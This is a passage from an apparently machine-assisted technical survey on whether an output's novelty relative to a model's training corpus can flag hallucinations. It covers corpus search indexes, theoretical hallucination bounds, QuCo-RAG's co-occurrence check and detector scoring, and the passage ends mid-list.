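# Whether novelty relative to training data can flag unreliable or fabricated model outputs

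## What novelty relative to training data means and how it is measured

A language model learns to write text from a very large collection of existing text, called its training corpus. Novelty relative to training data is the degree to which a model's output, or the input it responds to, is absent from that corpus. Researchers have measured it to study copying, creativity and generalization. It might also help with oversight, where people often have to decide whether to rely on an answer they cannot check. An answer with no precedent in the corpus may deserve more suspicion than one with many precedents.

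In an example from *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. The model had the right director, Xawery Żuławski, but named his mother as Anna Żuławski instead of Małgorzata Braunek. The wrong name looks plausible, at least to a reader who does not know that a Polish woman would normally be Żuławska. An overseer without that knowledge could still check whether the training data ever linked Xawery Żuławski to an Anna Żuławski. Min and colleagues searched a corpus of about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found no passage that contained both names. The missing link did indicate an error in this case, but it is much less obvious that it would do so reliably for other questions and other models. That depends partly on how novelty is defined and measured.

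### Tokens, training and probability

A language model reads and writes text one token at a time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. A finished model can therefore attach a probability to every token it writes. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, because multiplying the probabilities in a long text gives an extremely small number, whereas logarithms can be added. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6. A log-probability close to zero is commonly treated as confidence, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the probabilities also reflect uncertainty over phrasing,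 which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training data of one version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. More than 99% of that is pretraining data, used in the long first stage of training on general text. OLMo is unusual because anyone can inspect its training data. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) distinguishes fully open models such as OLMo from open-weight models, whose developers publish the model but not its data, and proprietary models, whose developers publish neither. The most advanced models are proprietary, so most direct evidence about novelty comes from smaller, fully open ones.

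Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text or facts because it trained on them. Text that appears often in the corpus is easier to retain, but a model can train on a sentence without retaining it. Searching the corpus can therefore show whether a sentence is there, but not whether the model memorized it.

### Hallucination and fabrication

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations have more than one origin, and *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) sorts samples of them by what the training data contained. Models often gave the wrong college for a US senator even though the corpus contained the right one. In programming tasks, the false item was frequently in the corpus. OLMo's code relied on 73 Python packages that are missing from the official package index, and 28 of those names occur in its training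 data. Some such names belong to files inside someone's own project, or to packages that their developers have since withdrawn. The paper calls an error a fabrication only when the corpus contains neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An overseer who does not know the correct fact cannot fully apply that last test, so it is more practical to define a fabrication slightly more broadly, as a hallucination with no counterpart in the training corpus. A senator's wrong college then counts as a fabrication if no document contains the same error. A package name that the model picked up from the corpus does not count, and a novelty search would not flag it. The whole approach is therefore limited to catching errors that the model did not copy.

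Farquhar and colleagues use a related term, confabulation, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Both are real mutations with their own literature, so the wrong answer need not contain any unfamiliar words. Whether a claim is arbitrary depends on how the model behaves over repeated attempts, whereas whether it is fabricated, in the sense above, depends on the corpus.

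### Three meanings of "novel"

Lexical novelty, the most literal kind, is the degree to which an output's exact word sequences are absent from the training corpus. To measure it, researchers break the output into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and check which of them the corpus contains. If each word is one token, "the mother of the director" is a 5-gram that contains two 4-grams.

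Semantic novelty is the degree to which an output's meaning is absent from the training data, whatever the wording. An output can have new wording but a familiar meaning, or mostly familiar wording but a new meaning. In one *OLMoTrace* demonstration, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and those words appear verbatim in its training data. If it had written instead that Seattle put up its best-known tower in time for the fair it hosted in 1962, the claim would be the same, but an exact search for that sentence would very probably find nothing. If it had kept the original wording but changed 1962 to 1964, nearly every short n-gram would still match, but the claim would be new and false.

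*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) measures semantic novelty with an embedding, a function φ that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all documents d in the corpus, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An output that restates a document in the corpus scores near zero, even if the two share few words.

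A third meaning of novelty is that the situation is new to the model. A question about a football match played after the developers collected the training data puts the model outside what it learned, and so does a request in a format or setting that the data barely covers. The model may still reply in ordinary sentences. Overseers who care more about unusual behavior than about single facts will mostly be interested in this kind of novelty.

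### Three ways to measure it

The most direct method is corpus lookup, which means searching the training text for all or part of the output. When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers sometimes search an open corpus instead, assuming that large web collections overlap heavily.

Membership inference uses only a model's behavior to score how likely the model is to have trained on a text, so it doesn't require searching the training corpus. Davydov and colleagues note that this is narrower than measuring semantic novelty, because it tests for one particular text and the corpus may contain the same information in other words.

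The remaining method looks for a familiarity signal, a sign inside the model or in its output probabilities that it has learned about the subject. In principle, this measures memorization more directly than a corpus count can, but it does not show which documents, if any, the model learned from.

### Looking up a phrase among trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query is impractical. Counting all n-grams in advance does not work well either, because the tables become too large. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of every 5-gram in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and that table size grows almost exponentially with n. Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

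Take a corpus of eight words: "the film won and the film made money". It has eight endings, one starting at each word. Sorted alphabetically, they are:

| Rank | Ending | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the film made money | 4 |
| 2 | film made money | 6 |
| 3 | film won and the film made money | 2 |
| 4 | made money | 7 |
| 5 | money | 8 |
| 6 | the film made money | 5 |
| 7 | the film won and the film made money | 1 |
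| 8 | won and the film made money | 3 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 4, 6, 2, 7, 8, 5, 1, 3. The endings don't need to be stored separately, since each number gives the position in the original text where an ending starts.

A search for "the film" starts in the middle of the list, at rank 4. "Made money" comes before "the film" alphabetically, so any match must lie in ranks 5 to 8. The middle of that range is rank 6, where the ending begins with "the film". Sorting puts all endings with the same beginning next to each other, so the only remaining step is to find where the block of matches starts and stops. It runs from rank 6 to rank 7, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1.

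A search for "the film lost" ends between ranks 5 and 6, and neither neighbor begins with those three words, so the count is zero. The neighbor that matches the most words from the start of the query still shows how much of it the corpus contains, in this case "the film". Liu and colleagues use this shortcut in OLMoTrace, which finds the longest match from each position in a model's response and traces a response of about 450 tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

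Each step of such a binary search halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion endings takes about 40 steps. The infini-gram index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the pointer. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens is therefore about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in two days. The index stays on disk, and counting an n-gram of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with a total of five trillion tokens.

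Counts also give a graded measure of novelty. In the toy corpus, "the film" is followed once by "won" and once by "made", so each continuation gets a probability of one half, and "lost" gets zero. If the full sequence of preceding words never occurs in the corpus, infini-gram drops words from the front until the remaining sequence does. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of creativity in text, uses similar probabilities to compute an expression's perplexity, which rises as the expression becomes less predictable from the corpus.

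A zero count for a long phrase means little by itself, because people and models both normally produce new wording. Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens and found that, for a typical token, only about the six tokens before it appeared in the corpus as an exact sequence. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a substantial share of the 4-grams and longer sequences in its test questions never appear verbatim in the training data.

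Later systems make different trade-offs between speed, size and flexibility. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text and made 46 terabytes searchable, but a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing for similar, extra or missing words. This helps find paraphrases, but its measure gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62 out of 1, even though the difference matters when checking who won what.

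### Scoring a detector

An overseer using any novelty measure has to decide which outputs to flag. Suppose a model gives eight answers, each scored for novelty from 0 to 10. The three false answers score 9, 7 and 4. The five true answers score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Three false answers and five true ones make 15 pairs. The false answer with score 9 scores higher than all five true answers, the one with 7 scores higher than four, and the one with 4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks by sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning.

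AUROC describes the ranking as a whole, but using a detector means picking a threshold. Flagging every score of 6 or more catches two of the three false answers but also flags one of the five true ones. That is a false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs flagged, of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches all three errors but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of errors at the low false alarm rates that a busy overseer could tolerate.

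The burden also depends on how common errors are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are false, a detector that catches two thirds of them with a 20% false alarm rate will flag about 33 false answers and 190 true ones. Only about one in seven flagged answers would be false.

### Where researchers disagree

Min and colleagues hold that a claim with no support in the training data is probably a hallucination. Davydov and colleagues treat novelty as a sign that a model can generalize, which implies that much novel output may be correct. A third view is that the model itself is better evidence of what it has learned than any count over its corpus. The choice between these views depends on how well such counts separate true answers from false ones, whether membership inference can replace searching the corpus when the corpus is secret, and how badly common phrases and rewording distort the measurement. For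 oversight, it also matters whether the signal remains reliable under impersonation, deliberate disguise and unusual behavior.

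## The case that claims without support in the training data are probably fabricated

The main theoretical argument for suspecting unsupported claims concerns facts that a model saw once or never in training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that even if their training text contains no errors, certain models must state falsehoods at a minimum rate, which is approximately the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. QuCo-RAG, the system behind the Żuławski example, applies a related idea to single claims. It searches the training corpus for the names in a claim and, if they never appear together, looks the claim up elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show that such a check works, so the check needs separate evidence.

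### Why a calibrated model must get some facts wrong

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and nothing else in a corpus would reveal what she ate. The proof does not cover systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, which a model can learn from the rules of arithmetic even if no document makes that comparison.

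Any corpus will be missing some arbitrary facts, and the Good-Turing estimate gives a way to judge how many. For example, a corpus might consist of ten statements about birthdays, with one person's birthday appearing three times, another's twice, and five more once each. Five of the ten statements then report a fact that the other nine do not contain, so it is reasonable to expect that an eleventh would report an unseen birthday about half the time. In general, the estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of statements.

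The next step depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in natural text. In the birthday example, a calibrated model will also state unseen birthdays about half the time. For these birthdays, nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

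Ten statements are far too few for a guarantee. For larger corpora, the simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the Good-Turing estimate, and C is the model's miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1. If n is one million, M is 20%, C is 5%, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. At least 14% of the model's statements of this kind must then be false.

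The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these simplifications to show that hallucination arises even under ideal conditions. Two other assumptions, calibration and regularity, matter more. Standard training on a large corpus pushes a model toward calibration, but the later training that turns the model into an assistant tends to reduce both calibration and hallucination. Regularity means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

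The bound also does not give a statistical reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, yet models had become notorious for inventing references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. A corpus search might still catch an invented title.

### Tests and revisions of the bound

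In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 movie records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The final rate of about 50% is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

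They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on synthetic biographies. With 28% of facts seen once, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. This made T5-Small overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%, with little change in its accuracy on direct questions. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The hallucination rate therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as on what the corpus contains, which limits what we can learn from corpus counts.

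*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". It compares writing with the task of sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this sorting by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The paper shows that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus small corrections. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model makes many errors when it sorts birthdays absent from its training data, and also when it writes them.

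For arbitrary facts, the new bound is:

error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C

S is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and C is again a measure of miscalibration. The change matters for birthdays, where W is 364. The 2023 formula subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, which usually leaves no positive minimum error rate. The new formula subtracts 2/364, or about 0.005. With 100 million examples, perfect calibration and an S of 20%, a model must get at least 18% of the birthday answers wrong.

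Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have not yet gone through later training. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that finished models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

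### Whether all unseen claims are equally doubtful

Neither bound gives an overseer the probability that a particular unseen claim is false. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closer without requiring calibration. They keep the regularity assumption and suppose that the world contains at most K true statements. If U statements are missing from the corpus, the probability that any one of them is true is at most K/U. With 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, that is at most 0.1%. Almost everything a novelty detector flagged would then be false.

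This conclusion nearly restates the assumption. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the corpus makes no unseen statement more likely than another, unseen statements are almost all false. Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs missing from the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment did not test whether novel factual claims are false.

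Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model can state essentially no true claims that are absent from its training data. They replace the regularity assumption with a frontier, a set of unseen claims that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the claims a model generates from this frontier are true with average probability γ, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination on the frontier. When γ is 20%, the model makes one discovery for every four hallucinations.

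They also trained two open-weight models on data about known materials and varied the share of chemical systems (combinations of elements) that appeared only once. The models had to name the exact formula of a material with given properties, and the correct answers had entered the database only after the training data was collected. Models with more once-seen systems in their training data made more correct discoveries. On other unseen materials, from the same period as the training data, both discoveries and hallucinations increased. The share of items seen only once, which predicts fabrication in Kalai and Vempala's theory, therefore also predicted correct novel answers.

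Regularity is a fair approximation for birthdays, but not for chemical formulas, because a model can learn which combinations are plausible. Claims without support in the training data are therefore most suspect when they involve names, dates, family ties and other details that a reader could not work out from general knowledge.

### Evidence that models know rare facts less well

Before anyone used corpus counts to check claims, researchers had shown that models answer questions about rare facts badly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest models with public training data, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such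 documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were probably not just harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate. BLOOM is now an old model, and larger models in the study were more accurate, but the general problem remains. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models still lose or distort infrequent knowledge.

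Two features of the study limit what it shows about detection. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention the correct answer, which an overseer usually doesn't know. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, reasoning that a zero probably came from an error in recognizing the names. The study therefore doesn't test zero counts, which QuCo-RAG treats as its main sign of a hallucination.

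### How QuCo-RAG checks a claim

QuCo-RAG is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Some systems do this once per question. Others decide when to retrieve while the model is answering, usually based on its probabilities or other internal signals. Min and colleagues argue that these signals are unreliable because models are often confident when they are wrong, so QuCo-RAG bases the decision on the training corpus instead.

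The first check happens before the model writes anything. A small model picks out the entities in the question, such as people, films and places, and the system counts how often each occurs in the corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia with the original question and gives the model the top three passages.

The second check runs after each sentence. The small model converts the sentence into triplets of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Xawery Żuławski, mother, Anna Żuławski). For each triplet, the system computes

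cooc(h, t) = the number of passages in the corpus that contain both h and t

where a passage is a window of 1,000 tokens. If the lowest count for any triplet in the sentence is below 1, the system runs a new search and has the model write the sentence again. It uses the lowest count because a single unsupported claim is enough to make a sentence doubtful. The formula leaves out the relation because people express relations in many ways, such as "employed by" and "worked at", while names vary less. A count above zero therefore shows only that two names appear near each other, and not that the claim about them is true.

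Both checks contributed in the case of *Polish-Russian War*:

1. Without any lookup, the model named the director as Igor Maslennikov and his mother as Natalia Maslennikova. Both answers were wrong.
2. QuCo-RAG found that the film's title was rare in the corpus, so it searched Wikipedia with the question. With the retrieved passages, the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director.
3. The model then gave the wrong mother, as described earlier, and the co-occurrence count of zero triggered a search for "Xawery Żuławski mother". This query left out the doubtful name, and the model corrected its answer.

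DRAGIN, which relies on signals inside the model, measured little uncertainty at the wrong director's name. The uncertainty rose only at the mother's name, and DRAGIN then searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother", which repeated the mistake.

### Results

Min and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, which require a model to combine several facts. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The alternatives included no lookup, one lookup per question, a lookup after every sentence, and several systems based on the model's own signals.

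| Model | 2Wiki: no lookup | 2Wiki: best alternative | 2Wiki: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no lookup | HotpotQA: best alternative | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
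| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

For the three OLMo-2 models, QuCo-RAG scored 5 to 12 points above the best alternative. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.4%, while the best alternative reached 63.4%.

Min and colleagues also grouped the 2WikiMultihopQA questions by how often their entities occur in the corpus. Without lookups, OLMo-2-7B answered 11 to 13% correctly when the entities averaged 50 occurrences or fewer, and 23 to 30% when they averaged more. Rarity is therefore a sign of weaker knowledge, but not a very precise one, because the model still got about three quarters of the answers wrong when the average was above 5,000. QuCo-RAG added 10 points for entities that never occur in the corpus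 and 17 points for the most frequent ones, so much of the benefit came from questions that had passed the entity check.

In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, OLMo-2-7B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 32.7 to 30.2 without the entity check and to 27.6 without the co-occurrence check. The co-occurrence check, which tests whether a claim has support in the training data, therefore contributed more to the score.

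### What the co-occurrence check catches and misses

Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of how many false claims the system recognized, so Min and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers per benchmark and had another model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, mark the hallucinated sentences. The co-occurrence check had flagged 95 of 183 on HotpotQA (52%) and 95 of 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA (47%). It missed about half of the errors even though the researchers had the right corpus and the questions were mostly about named entities.

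Among the misses, 68% on HotpotQA and 59% on 2WikiMultihopQA stated the wrong relation between two entities that do appear together in the corpus. For example, a sentence might name a film's producer as its director, which is a new claim about two names that have appeared together many times.

Min and colleagues tried an additional check for such cases. When the two entities co-occur, the system also searches for the exact phrase made up of the head, relation and tail, and flags the sentence if the phrase never occurs. This raised detection to 81% on HotpotQA and 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also added 2.1 to 2.4 points of accuracy, but required 39 to 51% more lookups.

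The improvement in detection is hard to interpret because the sample included only wrong answers. A checker that flagged every sentence would score 100% on the same test. The stricter check probably flags many true sentences too, since few true statements appear in a corpus in exactly the form "head relation tail", but the analysis gives no false alarm rate for either version.

The closest evidence comes from a later project that shares an author with QuCo-RAG. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) manually checked 700 sentences from models' answers. They found that 24% of the sentences whose subject and object never co-occurred were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object co-occurred at least 20 times. The co-occurrence count therefore helps predict whether a sentence is correct, but a rule that treated every sentence with a count of zero as a fabrication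 would have been wrong about one time in four.

Even this is not a false alarm rate, which is the share of all correct sentences that had a count of zero. The figures may also differ for QuCo-RAG, because Fan and colleagues counted in Wikipedia, a much smaller collection than OLMo-2's corpus, and searched for the main words in each name instead of the full name. More true pairs should co-occur in a larger corpus, but a search for full names will miss some pairs that appear under an alias.

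### Better detection or better lookups

QuCo-RAG's accuracy gains could come from recognizing false claims, looking up more information or searching more effectively. One result seems to favor recognition. On 2WikiMultihopQA with OLMo-2-7B, the system scored 27.6 when it used only the entity check, which led it to make lookups for about three quarters of the questions. Making one lookup for every question scored 23.7. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing when to look something up can be better than always doing so.

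Their breakdown by entity frequency, however, suggests that skipping lookups didn't improve accuracy. The entity check skips the lookup when the average frequency is at least 1,000. On those questions, the system with one lookup per question scored 29 to 30%, and the model without lookups scored 24 to 26%. Skipping them should therefore have lowered the overall score by about one point, but the entity check scored about four points higher. Most of that lead probably comes from other differences between the systems, such as how they prompt the model or use the passages.

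The number of lookups does not explain the whole gain either. The alternative that searches after every sentence made about five lookups per question and scored 21.1, while QuCo-RAG made 2.6 and scored 32.7. However, that alternative uses the model's latest sentence as its query, including any false name in it. QuCo-RAG searches only for the head entity and the relation, which is better for finding the missing fact whether or not the claim was false.

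Additional lookups also helped when the evidence of an error was weaker. When Min and colleagues raised the co-occurrence threshold from 1 to 20, the system checked more claims that had some support in the corpus. Lookups rose from 2.6 to 3.2 per question, and the score rose to 34.3. A cleaner test of detection would compare QuCo-RAG with a version that uses the same queries, rewriting, and total number of lookups, but triggers them after randomly chosen sentences. If QuCo-RAG still scored higher, the advantage would come from choosing the right sentences. The current results show that the whole system works well, but not how much of its success depends on recognizing fabrications.

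### Using another model's corpus

For the four models in the table whose training data is undisclosed, Min and colleagues searched OLMo-2's corpus instead. They argue that this proxy is good enough because large training corpora share many sources, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative for all four, by 2.7 to 14.1 points. For GPT-5-chat, released in 2025, the gains were 8.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.5 on HotpotQA.

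Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found strong similarity between five open collections. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. But most of those questions concerned facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and the comparison left out questions with none. Two collections can have very similar sets of common facts and still contain different rare ones, and the co-occurrence check depends on the rare ones.

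The accuracy gains also don't show that the proxy reveals what GPT-5-chat learned. If two names never appear together in four trillion tokens of text, a claim that connects them may well be false no matter which model makes it. In that case the corpus works as a reference collection, which can be just as useful for finding errors but does not measure novelty relative to the model's own training data. A private document in that data could support a true claim that looks new in the proxy.

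### A flag that triggers a lookup and a flag that serves as a verdict

The missing false alarm rate matters less for QuCo-RAG than it would for most forms of oversight. When the system flags a true sentence, it searches Wikipedia, and the model can write the same sentence again with better support. Min and colleagues argue that an unnecessary lookup causes only a short delay, whereas a missed hallucination produces a wrong answer. Given this difference, it makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging.

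A lookup can make answers worse, though. One lookup per question lowered Llama-3-8B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 29.5 to 12.9. GPT-4.1's score on HotpotQA fell from 40.1 to 8.9 when it used its own web search, probably because the results were noisy. False alarms do little harm only if the search usually finds relevant text and the model can ignore the rest.

Fan and colleagues instead use the counts in training, where a single misjudged sentence has little effect because training averages over many. Their method, CorVer, gives the model a small penalty for sentences whose entities rarely or never co-occur and a small reward for those whose entities co-occur at least 20 times. Because the counts are noisy, it also gives a separate reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of models and standard benchmarks.

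Min and colleagues suggest that a model could decline to answer when its claims lack support in the corpus. A false alarm would then remove a correct answer, and no later step would restore it. The system would tend to reject true statements about recent events, correct discoveries and facts about obscure people along with invented claims. For example, a corpus collected in 2024 contains no sports results from 2025, so correct reports of those results would lack support.

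The share of flags that are wrong also grows as models improve, because most flags can fall on true statements when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. About one in four flags was wrong in Fan and colleagues' audit, but most could be wrong if the same check were used on a much more accurate model. A flag could still be a good reason to look something up, but it would not be enough to conclude that the statement was fabricated.

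## The case that novel output is often correct

Researchers who study generalization treat novelty as a sign of success, because a model that could only repeat its training text would do little more than a search engine does. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define the task so that a generator, given samples from an unknown language, must produce valid strings that are not among them. Davydov and colleagues likewise call novelty a key indicator of a model's ability to generalize. If they are right, a detector that flags novel output to catch errors will also flag a model's best output.

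### Why producing valid text can be easier than judging it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a language as any set of strings, such as all the true statements about some subject. An algorithm receives strings from the language one at a time, and its only other information is that the language is on a list of candidates, which may be infinite. They proved that for every countable list, some algorithm eventually produces only new strings that belong to the language.

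Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that using the same samples to learn to detect when a model produces output outside the language is as hard as identifying the language itself, which is impossible for most lists of candidates.

For example, suppose the valid strings are either all integers or all integers from some lowest value upward. The samples so far run from −7 to 12. The number 13 is new, and it is valid in either case. The number −8 may or may not be valid, and no number of samples is sure to settle whether there is a lowest valid integer, because any finite set of samples has a lowest value. A novelty check would flag both 13 and −8.

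A corpus lookup faces a similar problem, since a corpus doesn't come with labels marking false statements. Karbasi and colleagues found that detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector also receives labeled examples of errors. However, their theorem concerns detectors that must eventually be right every time, so it doesn't rule out a flag that is right often enough to be useful.

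### How much ordinary output is new

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures n-novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training corpus. If the corpus contained only "hello" and "world", and each letter were a token, the output "lloyd" would have one novel letter out of five, two novel pairs out of four, and two novel four-letter sequences out of two.

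One study compared text from the Pythia models with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the models' training data was collected. The models have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. In the largest model's text, 8% of 2-grams were novel, compared with 5% in the human text. For n-grams longer than four tokens, the model's text was less novel than the human text. For example, 93% of its 10-grams were novel, compared with 98% of the human ones.

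Larger models were also less novel than smaller ones. For each token in a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the Pile. The average rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model to 6.2 for the largest, and was 4.7 for the human text. Many of the long matches were software licenses and standard code. One 64-token stretch of the Apache license occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

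These results only partly support the view that novelty reflects ability, since larger models copied more. But even the largest model's 10-grams were nearly all new, so flagging unseen phrases of that length would flag almost everything it wrote. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had already found novelty in grammar too, with most sentences from earlier models having an overall structure that no training sentence had.

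In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers rated expressions in fiction by people and by models. To count as creative, an expression had to be original, make sense and fit its context. Among the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of ratings did not meet that standard. This figure makes the novel text look worse than it was, because the raters found few expressions original and marked only 8% of all expressions as out of place.

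Another result from the study better supports using novelty as a flag. In text from two OLMo models, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern that did not appear in human text. For OLMo-2, a one-standard-deviation rise in novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about 38%. Novelty was therefore a mild warning sign of poor fit in the models' writing, but because the text was fiction, the result doesn't show whether novelty also signals factual errors.

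*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) avoids rewarding nonsense by scoring novelty as the harmonic mean of n-gram originality and quality. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18. This is sensible for judging creative work, but an overseer who hoped to infer quality from novelty would still have to judge quality separately.

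### Measuring the novelty of meaning

Davydov and colleagues' semantic measure defines an output's novelty as its distance in meaning from the nearest document in the corpus, so a paraphrase does not count as new. A single close document is enough to make an output familiar. If a corpus held three documents whose cosine similarities with the output were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the novelty would be 1 − 0.9, or 0.1.

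In practice they approximate this in three steps:

1. Retrieval. They cut the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, embed each chunk, and find the 100 chunks closest to the output.
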